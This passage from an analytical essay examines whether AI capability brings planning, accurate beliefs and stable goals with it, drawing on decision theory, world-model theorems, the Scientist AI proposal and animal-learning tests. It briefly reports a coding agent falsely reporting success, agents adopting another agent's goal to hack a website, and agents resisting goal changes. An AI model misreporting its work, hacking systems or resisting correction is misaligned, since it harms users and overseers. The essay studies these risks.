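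In the company's comparison over time, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Both rates rose by about 22 percentage points, but the first doubled while the second nearly tripled, so which grew faster depends on whether growth is measured in points or as a ratio. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not isolate changes in ability. If researchers had stopped assigning tasks that agents usually failed, success rates would have risen even with the same agents.

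Uneven success is still a reason to report separate scores for different tasks. A manager who knew only that agents succeeded about half the time would assign them too little monitoring and too much of the code they usually get wrong.

### Goals and effort

None of the analyses that produced general factors in AI models included goal stability or goal-directedness. Their benchmarks give a model a question or a task and mark the result. A model can lose marks by dropping its goal partway through or by making a mistake in its plan, and the score doesn't show which happened. Kan and colleagues include alignment among their 11 fields, but as a field of work, like chip design or law, rather than as a test of the model's own goals.

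The studies of goals have the opposite limitation, because they cover few models. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was fairly stable across tasks and not strongly related to ability, but they tested only eight models. With so few, two unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty, and a fairly strong relation could easily be missed. The study of goal drift in the investment fund had just four models.

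A better test would measure each capacity in several separate ways in the same models, including how carefully they work when nobody is checking and whether they keep to a goal under pressure. It would need models from many developers, with enough of them at a similar level of ability that scale didn't dominate the results. Such a sample would be hard to collect because there are few leading developers. Researchers could enlarge it by training more models themselves, but the capacities might then vary together only because the researchers had trained those models in similar ways.

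## Whether growing ability must bring all the capacities with it

Even a perfect correlation between the capacities of existing models would not show that greater ability must bring the other capacities with it, since developers may have worked on all of them at once. There are several arguments that an agent that becomes capable enough must also acquire consistent preferences, accurate beliefs or lasting goals, but each argument links only some of the capacities.

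### Money pumps and utility functions

Coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent agents suffer. Suppose Bruno, the librarian who prefers westerns to romances, romances to thrillers and thrillers to westerns, owns a western. A bookseller offers him a thriller in exchange for the western and 1 euro, and he accepts because he prefers thrillers. He then pays 1 euro to swap the thriller for a romance, and another to swap the romance for his original western, which leaves him 3 euros poorer with the same book.

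If capable agents avoid such losses, the argument goes, their preferences will fit together so well that they behave as if maximising expected utility. The step to expected utility relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which give each outcome a probability. Write *X* ≽ *Y* if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* if it strictly prefers *X*. The theorem has four axioms:

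- Completeness: for any *X* and *Y*, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*.
- Transitivity: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- Independence: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then a lottery that gives *X* with probability *p* and otherwise *Z* is strictly better than one that gives *Y* with probability *p* and otherwise *Z*, for any *Z* and any *p* between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, then some mixture of *X* and *Z* is strictly better than *Y*, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse.

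Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. If she also prefers coffee to ditchwater, then under the continuity axiom she must accept some tiny risk of ditchwater to get tea instead of coffee. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function gives higher expected utility to whichever lottery the agent prefers. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale.

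Rohin Shah objects that this representation does not rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour can be coherent, because the agent's utility function could rate that history above every other. For example, a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that rates exactly those twitches highest. Armstrong and Mindermann's "fully rational" reading of an agent works the same way. Even Bruno may be coherent, since he may have valued the three trips to the bookshop enough to pay 3 euros for them.

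A money pump therefore works only on an agent that cares about where it ends up. The agent's preferences must also stay the same between trades, since each of Bruno's swaps would make sense if his tastes had just changed. The argument assumes some goal stability, so it can't be used to derive it.

*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Simplicity is one candidate. Describing the twitching robot by its utility function takes as long as listing its twitches, whereas the short description "it wants to win" predicts thousands of a chess program's moves. Orseau and colleagues used a similar idea to distinguish agents from devices.

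AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* offers another reply, that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents even if they prove nothing about any particular agent. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also between an apple and 2 dollars. A loaf worth 2 dollars is then worth both one apple and two apples to it, and the inconsistency can spread until the creature is indifferent between almost everything. Making its values consistent would give it something to pursue.

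Levine describes two possible sources of such pressure. Agents that trade in circles end up poorer, so competition may weed them out. Reinforcement learning gives an AI agent numerical rewards, which favours actions that lead to rewarded results. But Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, so the pressure may make an agent care about outcomes without determining which ones. Larger language models make fewer circular choices, but Ajayi and colleagues found no improvement with size when they edited the options.

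### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley doubts that avoiding losses leads to expected utility at all. Writers on AI had often cited "coherence theorems" to show that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley went through the usual candidates and concluded that none of them shows this:

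| Result | What it constrains | Does it concern avoidable losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences between lotteries | No |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences, from which it also derives probabilities | No |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | No |
| Dutch-book arguments | Degrees of belief and how they change | Yes |
| Complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations, if preferences are already complete and transitive | Yes |

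The results in the table link few of the capacities to one another. Dutch-book arguments give an agent a reason to have coherent probabilities and update them correctly, but they don't restrict its preferences, so Bruno could be a perfect Bayesian and still pay for a series of trades that returns him to the item he started with. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replies that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow and prefers Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser one, which covers any result showing that an agent must have some particular kind of coherence to avoid harming itself in some particular way. Several results in the table fit that definition, but even together they don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility.

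Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, which violates completeness, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

This seems to leave her open to a money pump. She starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone because she has already given up the egg and the dollar. He argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences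 are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards from the last one.

The policy replaces one capacity with others, since the woman has to remember what she turned down and think ahead. An agent with complete, consistent preferences would not need that memory.

*Why not subagents* argues for completeness from the point of view of a designer who thinks ahead. Suppose the woman is equally likely to start with the egg alone or the album. If she has the egg, someone will offer her the album for it. If she has the album, someone will offer her the egg and a dollar for it. If she refuses both swaps because she has no preference either way, she is equally likely to end up with the egg alone or the album. If she commits in advance to accepting both swaps, she is equally likely to end up with the album or the egg and a dollar. The second lottery is better because the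 egg comes with a dollar and the album is just as likely as before.

A designer would therefore want to build in the commitment, and the agent would then act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley calls this a cool result but denies that it makes maximising expected utility the only way to avoid dominated strategies. His reply seems right, because a woman who compares whole plans can see that accepting both swaps is better without deciding whether eggs are better than albums.

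### Why varied competence requires knowledge

Another group of arguments concerns beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough changes in its surroundings must have learned what causes what. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from loops of perception and action without any internal model, because the world is its own best model.

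Their proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a doctor has two drugs for an infection. The first cures patients who have strain A and carry a certain gene, and no others. The second cures 30 per cent of all patients. We vary the share of patients with strain A, tell the doctor what it is, and note the share at which she switches drugs. If an ideal doctor switches at 50 per cent, both drugs must cure equally many patients at that share. Half the patients then have strain A, so the proportion of them who carry the gene must be 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. Repeating this with other changes recovers the other probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

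The theorem covers a single decision that doesn't affect the environment and that serves a known utility function. The agent must know which change to the environment has happened and do almost as well as possible after every change in a large family. The better it does, the more accurate the recovered model. For a perfect agent the model is exact, except in rare, finely balanced environments. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the agent's objective.

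In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent succeeds if it presses a green button and the door then opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a red button and the door then opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. As the researchers raise *k*, it switches from red to green at 30, which reveals how often the lever opens the door.

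For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's behaviour. The agent can pursue goals with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would. For the lever, the largest possible errors are:

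| Sub-goals in sequence | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

If an agent does even a tenth as well as the best agent on goals with thousands of steps, it must have accurate knowledge.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, and that the agent sees all of it, can get from any situation to any other, and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Agents that choose partly at random still need the knowledge, but the model recovered from them is less accurate. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 situations and five actions. They recovered good models even from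 agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. If it picks one lever over another to open a door at once, its choice shows at most that the first lever is no worse. That could be true whether both levers work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

These theorems show that competence at varied tasks requires knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough for competence. Someone who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of how every move changes the board, but may still play terribly. The agent also doesn't have to plan with its model. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not how the agent uses it. They don't assume consistent preferences. The theorems don't show that the agent has stable goals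 either, because the researchers give it each goal. The same agent could water the plants in the morning and pull them up in the afternoon if given those goals.

Even knowledge of the world comes in more than one kind. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two lights in a control room always come on together because one triggers the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that room without knowing which light is the trigger, but if somebody disconnected one of the lights, the agent would need to know which one it was that triggered the other.

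### Learned search and wanting things

The theorems leave open whether capable systems plan. The strongest argument Krueger knows of for expecting them to plan is that the simplest solution to a complex enough task is a more agent-like process. If so, training would produce a learned optimiser, a part of the system that searches for good actions, even if nobody had designed one.

A network that has to solve ten mazes can memorise ten routes. But a 20-by-20 grid in which any square may be a wall has more than 10<sup>120</sup> possible layouts, too many to memorise, while the code for a search method such as A* fits on a page. If training favours simple solutions, it should produce something like a search. It may also produce a mixture of search and habit. GPT-OSS-20B, which solved locked-door mazes almost perfectly, sometimes still fetched the key after researchers had removed the door.

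This argument ties broad ability to planning. A search also needs a target, but the target may differ from what training rewarded, and it may be temporary. A* searches for a path to whichever exit it is given and stops when it reaches it. Shah's example of a useful system without goals of its own is Google Maps, which plans a route to any address but has no goal of getting the driver there.

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a stronger claim, that being able to do long tasks goes with wanting things. He used "wanting" in a behavioural sense, to mean persistently finding new ways to reach the same target. Unforeseen obstacles keep arising in long tasks, and a system needs this persistence to overcome them. Soares would therefore be very surprised if a system became good at long tasks without wanting things in this sense.

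If he is right, ability at long tasks brings planning, execution and a goal that stays stable for at least the length of the task. That seems nearly true by definition for tasks full of surprises, but less so for long tasks that repeat one easy step. It doesn't follow that the goal outlasts the task or belongs to the system in any deeper sense. Levine notes that hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026 after another AI agent gave it to them. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models that could work harder when asked did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly.

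Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in conversations published in 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI system might work out the best plan for a hypothetical situation without wanting anyone to carry it out. It would have to reason about consequences to find the plan, but would not choose its own words for their effects. Yudkowsky thought this distinction offered little safety, because the danger comes from a search powerful enough to find plans that work, whoever carries them out.

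Ngo distinguishes planning from having a goal, and Yudkowsky argues that strong planning is dangerous even without a goal behind it. Both could be right. A burglary plan is dangerous even if a novelist with no wish to rob the house wrote it. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that a planner must acquire lasting goals.

### How far self-improvement goes

An agent that lacks a capacity might try to acquire it. Krueger discusses an agent that can consider only a narrow range of hypotheses. The convergent rationality thesis predicts that, with enough computing power and experience, the agent would find ways to widen that range, perhaps by using resources in its environment and eventually by modifying itself. Krueger suspects such improvement often stops at a limit that depends on where the agent starts.

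Whether an agent can correct a fault in how it updates beliefs can depend on how bad the fault is to begin with. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he gives evidence too little weight, and each old case he reviews is twice as likely if he has this fault as if he doesn't. Someone who weighed the cases correctly would think the fault more likely than not after seven of them. A doctor who gives evidence half its proper weight would need 14 to reach the same conclusion, and could then correct himself. A doctor who gives evidence no weight would still put the chance at 1 per cent however many cases he reviewed, so he would never discover the fault.

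Other faults may not look like faults to the agent that has them. Krueger gives the example of an agent that follows causal decision theory, which means it judges an act by what the act causes. Suppose the agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1,000 euros. A reliable predictor has already put a million euros in the closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so a causal agent takes both and usually leaves with 1,000 euros. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, so it takes only the closed box and usually leaves with a million.

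If a causal agent hears on Monday that the predictor will study it on Tuesday, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that takes only the closed box, because the change will cause the predictor to fill that box. But if the predictor studied it last week, changing now can't affect what is in the box, so the agent has no reason to give up the extra 1,000 euros. It will replace its decision theory for future predictions and keep it for past ones. Krueger, who credits the explanation to Jessica Taylor, writes that a causal agent wants to become updateless but can't, because "you have to have been UDT all along". By its own standard, though, the agent has nothing left to correct, and philosophers still disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake.

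An agent may also be unable to approve a successor that reasons differently, or even one that reasons just as powerfully as it does. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves to be safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, which Levine states for a standard system of arithmetic, the system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor with the same proof system. It would have to check each action itself or accept a successor with a weaker proof system. This obstacle matters less for agents that accept high probability instead of proof, as people do when they trust a colleague.

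Self-improvement favours the capacities an agent already recognises as useful. Better beliefs and plans help with almost any goal, and an agent that foresees a change of goal may have a reason to prevent it. But an agent that cares only about its next action has no reason to become more far-sighted. Krueger adds that random changes and selection may push AI systems past limits they would not cross by improving themselves. Developers can also replace a program's decision theory, even if the program would not have chosen to.

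### Goals and beliefs in one formalism

Some theorists write goals and beliefs in the same mathematical language, which might suggest that they are one quantity after all. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine sets beside expected utility, a goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations an agent would like to receive. An unlikely observation is surprising, and surprise is measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. A creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest score on

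$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent observes at time *t* and *z<sub>t</sub>* is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is the surprise that the agent expects, measured against its goal. The second is how much it expects to learn about the hidden state. Belief updating uses a similar formula, which measures surprise against the agent's model of the world.

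Suppose a tea-drinker's goal distribution gives hot tea 0.9 and cold tea 0.1. She believes that a kettle will produce hot tea 80 per cent of the time and a microwave 50 per cent. If she would learn the same amount from each, only the first sum matters, and the lower sum is better. It is about 0.54 for the kettle and 1.20 for the microwave, so she uses the kettle. If she had the same beliefs but wanted cold tea, with the two goal probabilities reversed, the sum would be 1.86 for the kettle and still 1.20 for the microwave, so she would use the microwave.

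The formalism uses the same units for goals and beliefs, but it still needs both as separate quantities. Levine writes that if the goal distribution were just the agent's own prediction, the agent would seek out the most predictable place it could find, a dark and quiet room. To explain why real creatures don't do this, the theory has to include goals that differ from their forecasts and a reason to seek information.

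The first sum is also equivalent to expected utility, with the logarithm of *g* as the utility. Active inference therefore keeps the older formula's separation between beliefs and goals, though it adds a direct value for information.

### Agents with parts missing

If none of these arguments shows that a more capable agent must have all the capacities, engineers may be able to build one without some of them. This is Krueger's main argument against the convergent rationality thesis.

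But training can restore a capacity that a designer leaves out. A commenter on Krueger's post recalls that OpenAI once trained a simulated robot whose network had no memory from one moment to the next, and that the company's researchers believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Engineers who want to keep a capacity out therefore have to consider what the program can use outside itself as well as what they put in it.

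Another approach is to keep all the capacities but divide them among separate systems. People already do this. A doctor treating a patient in a coma knows the medicine, plans the treatment and carries it out, but takes the goal from the patient's recorded wishes. A management consultant can plan a company's expansion without caring whether it expands. In AI, one program might keep a map, another might propose routes and a third might drive, with the destination stored in a text file. An engineer could then replace the route planner without changing the goal, so the two would be causally separable.

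One objection is that the parts have to fit each other. Which information is worth having depends on the goal, so the program that keeps the map needs the vehicle's destination. A good planner will also send the vehicle to look at roads the map leaves blank. Each exchange between the parts takes time and may lose information, so a system trained as a whole may outperform one assembled from parts. The parts may also have their own goals, like a human consultant who recommends more consulting. And a system assembled from a map, a planner and a driver may itself be a complete agent, though none of its parts is.

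### Knowledge without goals

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is a highly capable system that understands the world but has no goals in it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would attach a measure of uncertainty to their output.

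Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to help scientists with research and to act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and people would decide how much risk to accept. If they had set a limit of 1 per cent and the estimate were 2 per cent, the guardrail would block the action.

Several safeguards are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Its training objective would not depend on how its answers affect the real world. It could also answer questions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might help her win, so without these safeguards a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that come true because people read them. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make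 such a system safer, because its training has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it.

The world-model theorems don't count against this proposal, because they show that broad competence requires knowledge, whereas a Scientist AI would need knowledge without the competence to act. The learned-search argument is a stronger objection. The training has a single best solution, but a real network only approximates it, and the approximation might contain a search for a different goal. More computing power helps only if it removes that search before the search does harm.

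A forecast for an imagined world without the forecast may also be wrong in the real one. For example, if a bank asks how likely a panic is, its customers may read the answer and react to it. The proposal also has to answer Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo. Bengio and colleagues want the system to help design experiments, which means finding actions that lead to useful results. Someone could ask it in the same way for the best route to a harmful result.

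Abram Demski, another commenter on Krueger's post, raises the related problem that even if a system never becomes an agent by itself, someone could apply the same technology to reinforcement learning, or ask a powerful system that generates imitations to imitate an agent. The Scientist AI might therefore make it easier to build a system with goals, even if it has none itself.

### People who want the whole package

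People may build such systems on purpose. Steven Byrnes replied to Krueger that he had never seen anyone argue for convergent rationality in the form Krueger described. He had always understood the concern as a simpler one, that people have real-world goals, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, and that the best way to achieve one is generally to build an agent that pursues it, at least until the agent becomes too powerful to control. Even if everyone in the discussion agreed not to build such agents, stopping everyone else forever would be hard.

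Shah broadly agrees. He thinks AI systems will probably be goal-directed because people want to achieve things and know how to build systems that pursue goals, not because of any theorem about utility. Krueger wants to keep this argument separate from his thesis, though he considers people deliberately building such systems the larger source of risk.

Capacities might rise together only because customers pay for agents that have all of them, as with the chess programs whose makers worked on both search depth and judgment. In that case, a change in what customers wanted, or in the law, could end the correlation. Such a change would have much less effect if growing ability itself produced the other capacities.

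Demski thinks that anyone who relies on the thesis being false needs to be very confident that it is. He doesn't hold the thesis himself, but he doesn't consider it obviously false. He suggests that even a 1 per cent chance that it is true has most of the same practical consequences as certainty. He doesn't apply this standard to every technology. Before testing an atomic bomb, nobody needed to prove that it would not become rational, because there was no reason to think it might. With AI there is at least some reason, since the intelligent things in nature are also relatively good at pursuing goals.

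Krueger agreed with the main point but disagreed with what he thought was the aim behind it, to look only for solutions that are almost certain to work. He preferred to reduce risk as fast as possible, including by making methods that look unsafe safer. Under his approach, a deliberately short-sighted system could be worth building even if it might not stay short-sighted.

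## Which combinations of capacities produce consequentialist behaviour

To check that a deliberately short-sighted system stays short-sighted, its builders have to find out which outcomes its actions depend on. Psychologists have the same problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or because it has pressed the lever so often that seeing it is enough to trigger the press.

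### Two tests from animal learning

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the same pellets, so those rats came to dislike them. When the rats were given the lever again, it delivered nothing, and the rats that disliked the pellets pressed it less than the others did. They couldn't have learned this from the lever, because pressing it had never brought them anything unpleasant. They must have combined their knowledge that pressing led to pellets with their knowledge that the pellets were now unpleasant.

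A year later, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets slowed down in the test, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. With enough practice, an action the rats had chosen for its outcome had become a habit.

The other standard test leaves the food just as attractive but breaks the link between the action and the outcome (the contingency). The experimenter delivers pellets just as often whether or not the rat presses, so a rat that presses to get food has no reason to continue. People face both tests at pedestrian crossings. Someone who presses the button to cross should stop pressing if she decides to stay on her side of the road, or if she learns that the lights run on a timer. The second case requires more of her, because she has to update a belief about what causes the lights to change.

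An experimenter can apply both tests to an AI agent, for example one that copies sales figures into a spreadsheet for a manager every Friday. For the outcome test, the experimenter emails the agent that the manager has left and nobody else reads the spreadsheet. For the contingency test, the email says that a script now fills in the same figures overnight. Neither email tells the agent to stop. A third email says only that the manager has moved to another floor, to check whether any news about the manager is enough to interrupt the work.

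An agent that keeps copying may not have read the email, or may not have inferred from it that nobody needs the spreadsheet. The experimenter can check by asking the agent whether anyone still needs it. If the agent answers correctly but keeps copying, it may be acting from habit or working for something else, such as the approval of whoever gave it the job. Failing the test shows only that the action doesn't depend on the outcome the experimenter made worthless.

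Passing the test is ambiguous too, because a language model has learned from many texts in which people drop cancelled projects and might stop without considering what the spreadsheet was for. Using unfamiliar outcomes would reduce this problem. For example, an agent could earn coloured tokens, with a new rule each round for which colours have value.

Some earlier experiments come close to an outcome test. When Arghal and colleagues removed the locked door from their grids, the key became useless, and GPT-OSS-20B left it alone in 83 per cent of attempts. Whether the model fetched the key therefore depended mostly on whether the key was useful. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did worse, since they worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked high than for outcomes they had ranked low.

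### Rules for combining capacities

Suppose two agents have scores from 0 to 1 for planning, beliefs and goal stability. The uneven agent scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the even agent scores 0.7 on all three:

| | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven agent | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Even agent | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Averaging an agent's capacity scores, multiplying them and taking the minimum are each correct for a different mixture of tasks. Suppose each demand a task makes on a capacity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an agent meets the demand if its score for that capacity is higher. If each task tests only one capacity, and the three kinds of task are equally common, the agent's success rate is the average of its scores. If each task tests all three capacities with independent demands, its success rate is the product. If each task makes the same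 demand on all three, its success rate is the minimum, because an agent whose weakest capacity meets the demand will meet it with the others too.

Researchers could therefore choose between the product and the minimum by checking whether the tasks that make an agent plan worse also make its beliefs less accurate and its goal less stable. Long tasks probably tend to be hard in all three ways, in which case the right measure would fall somewhere between the two. The average suits a job made up of small, separate duties.

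These rules predict success, but an agent can behave as a consequentialist, choosing every action for its outcome, and still fail at nearly everything. Consequentialist behaviour requires a forecast, a preference and a choice based on both. No two of these can make up for the lack of the third, so an average would be misleading here. But the forecast doesn't have to be accurate, because the definition concerns the outcomes the agent expects. The goal doesn't have to last either. An agent whose goal changed every hour could pass both tests within each hour.

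Sohl-Dickstein proposes a product of a different pair of quantities. He suggests that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{total capability} \times \text{fraction applied coherently}$$

Suppose a company's total capability rises from 10 to 20 as it grows, while the fraction it applies coherently falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its effective capability still rises, from 8 to 10, and would fall only if the fraction dropped below 0.4. His survey of intelligence and coherence couldn't show whether effective capability rises or falls in practice, because he told the people ranking intelligence to ignore how effectively each entity used it. He argues that researchers should measure effective capability directly, by experiment. The fraction applied coherently resembles Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which compares what a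 model achieves with what would be expected from its abilities.

The formula treats incoherent effort as wasted. That fits a company whose departments duplicate each other's work, but Sohl-Dickstein also counts self-sabotage as incoherence, and sabotage does more damage than waste. If the incoherent share of the company's effort undoes an equal amount of its coherent work, its effective capability falls from 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 to 20 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 as the company doubles in size. Whether a system becomes more effective as it gets more capable but less coherent therefore depends on what its incoherent effort does, as well as on how fast its capability grows.

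### Four profiles on short and long tasks

The length of a task also affects how much each capacity matters. Suppose the agents need good beliefs and a good plan only once, at the start, and each agent's goal stability score is its chance of keeping the same goal through each day. On a one-hour task, goal stability hardly matters, and the uneven agent succeeds about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the even agent. On a one-day task, the uneven agent succeeds about 24 per cent of the time and the even agent 34 per cent. On a two-day task, their success rates fall to about 7 and 24 per cent. The uneven agent would therefore do better than the even agent on a short test but worse on a long one.

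The same reasoning gives predictions for more extreme profiles:

| Profile | Short tasks | Long tasks | If the outcome becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planner, unstable goals | Does well | Leaves work half done | Stops |
| Stable goals, weak planner | Does well if the route is obvious | Persists but gets stuck | Stops |
| Accurate beliefs, short-sighted | Does well | Does well only if every step pays | Stops only if the outcome was immediate |
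| Optimiser with no model of the world | Does well in familiar conditions | Does well in familiar conditions | Carries on |

A strong planner with unstable goals can still do harm over long periods, even though it keeps abandoning its projects, because some of its actions go on having effects after it loses interest. If it orders 400 chairs for a concert on Monday and has forgotten about the concert by Tuesday, the chairs still arrive. Such an agent is safest where other people can easily reverse what it has started.

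An agent with a stable goal but poor planning keeps trying without looking for another route, like a wasp that keeps flying at a closed window when the one beside it is open. But persistence can make up for poor planning when each attempt takes little effort, as with a burglar who tries every door handle in the street and needs hardly any plan.

A short-sighted agent is like a driver with a perfect map who always takes the road that points most directly at her destination, which works until there is a river in the way. How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on the task. Krueger thinks an AI system that cares about only the next million years could still pursue its goals extremely competently. That horizon is effectively unlimited for any task people are likely to set.

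A system can be dangerous without behaving in a consequentialist way. Krueger's most unusual example has no model of the world and no way to plan, but its fixed responses happen to suit conditions on Earth extremely well, like the "grey goo" of science fiction, which turns everything it touches into copies of itself. He calculates that a replicator that could use any matter and doubled every minute would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day, ignoring the problem of transport. By doubling alone, one gram of it would outweigh the Earth after 93 minutes. It would fail both tests from animal learning because it has no expectations about outcomes for an experimenter to change.

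If people found a coating that the replicator couldn't digest, it couldn't work out a way around the problem, as a planner might. It would have to rely on chance variation among its copies.

Shah objected that nobody is trying to build systems that replicate as fast as possible. Developers are trying to increase intelligence, so he thought intelligence was the main worry, and that a general warning about other dangers gave him no reason to do anything differently. Krueger replied that developers are also trying to make systems as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks, and that systems operating freely in the world might create replicators by accident before anyone noticed. He considered a mixed profile more realistic, in which a system has serious flaws but thinks much faster than people and is very good at a few strategically important skills. Shah's objection is reasonable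 as advice about priorities, but it doesn't rule out such a system, so a low overall score for rationality doesn't show that a system is safe.

### What the published profiles would predict

Several published profiles of agency differ in which of these four systems they would pick out. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes a system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, power to affect the world directly, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality.

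Both schemes would flag the replicator because it has enormous power over its surroundings and needs no supervision. The five scores in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* would miss it because they measure how well an agent organises a task, not how much it can change its surroundings. The scores are suited to finding out why a software agent fails, but on their own they are a poor guide to danger.

The strong planner with unstable goals is harder to identify with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, because none of their four dimensions covers how long a goal lasts. *Defining AI Agents* does better because it lists temporal coherence, which means keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time, alongside goal-directed behaviour, autonomy, learning and interaction with the environment. Dung's separate entry for long-term planning would identify the short-sighted agent most directly.

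*Agentic Cognitive Depth* makes the most specific predictions. It predicts that agents with the same overall success rate will have different profiles, and that these differences will predict how each agent fails in use. Nobody has tested this yet, but the paper describes how to do so by changing one feature of a task at a time. To test whether an agent changes course when it should, an experimenter inserts different kinds of error into the results its tools return. An agent that repeats the same call after every error is responding by habit, like the wasp, while one that identifies the kind of error and changes its approach is using some model of the situation, as a real planner would.

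The paper also gives an example of what a single score doesn't show. A coding agent has to repair a failing test. It finds the right correction, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", but a different error then appears. While fixing the new error, it overwrites its earlier correction, and it reports success without rerunning the test. Each step looks sensible in isolation, and the final score shows only that the agent failed. The profile would show that the failure came from the agent's memory of its own edits, its response to the new error and its lack of a final check.

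These scores also help determine when it is useful to describe a system as having beliefs and desires. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behaviour only if it handles context and history well, and attributing desires helps only if it changes course in response to feedback. If an agent never changes course, an observer has no reason to say that it wants one outcome more than another. This second condition is close to the tests from animal learning.

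### Agents with an impossible task

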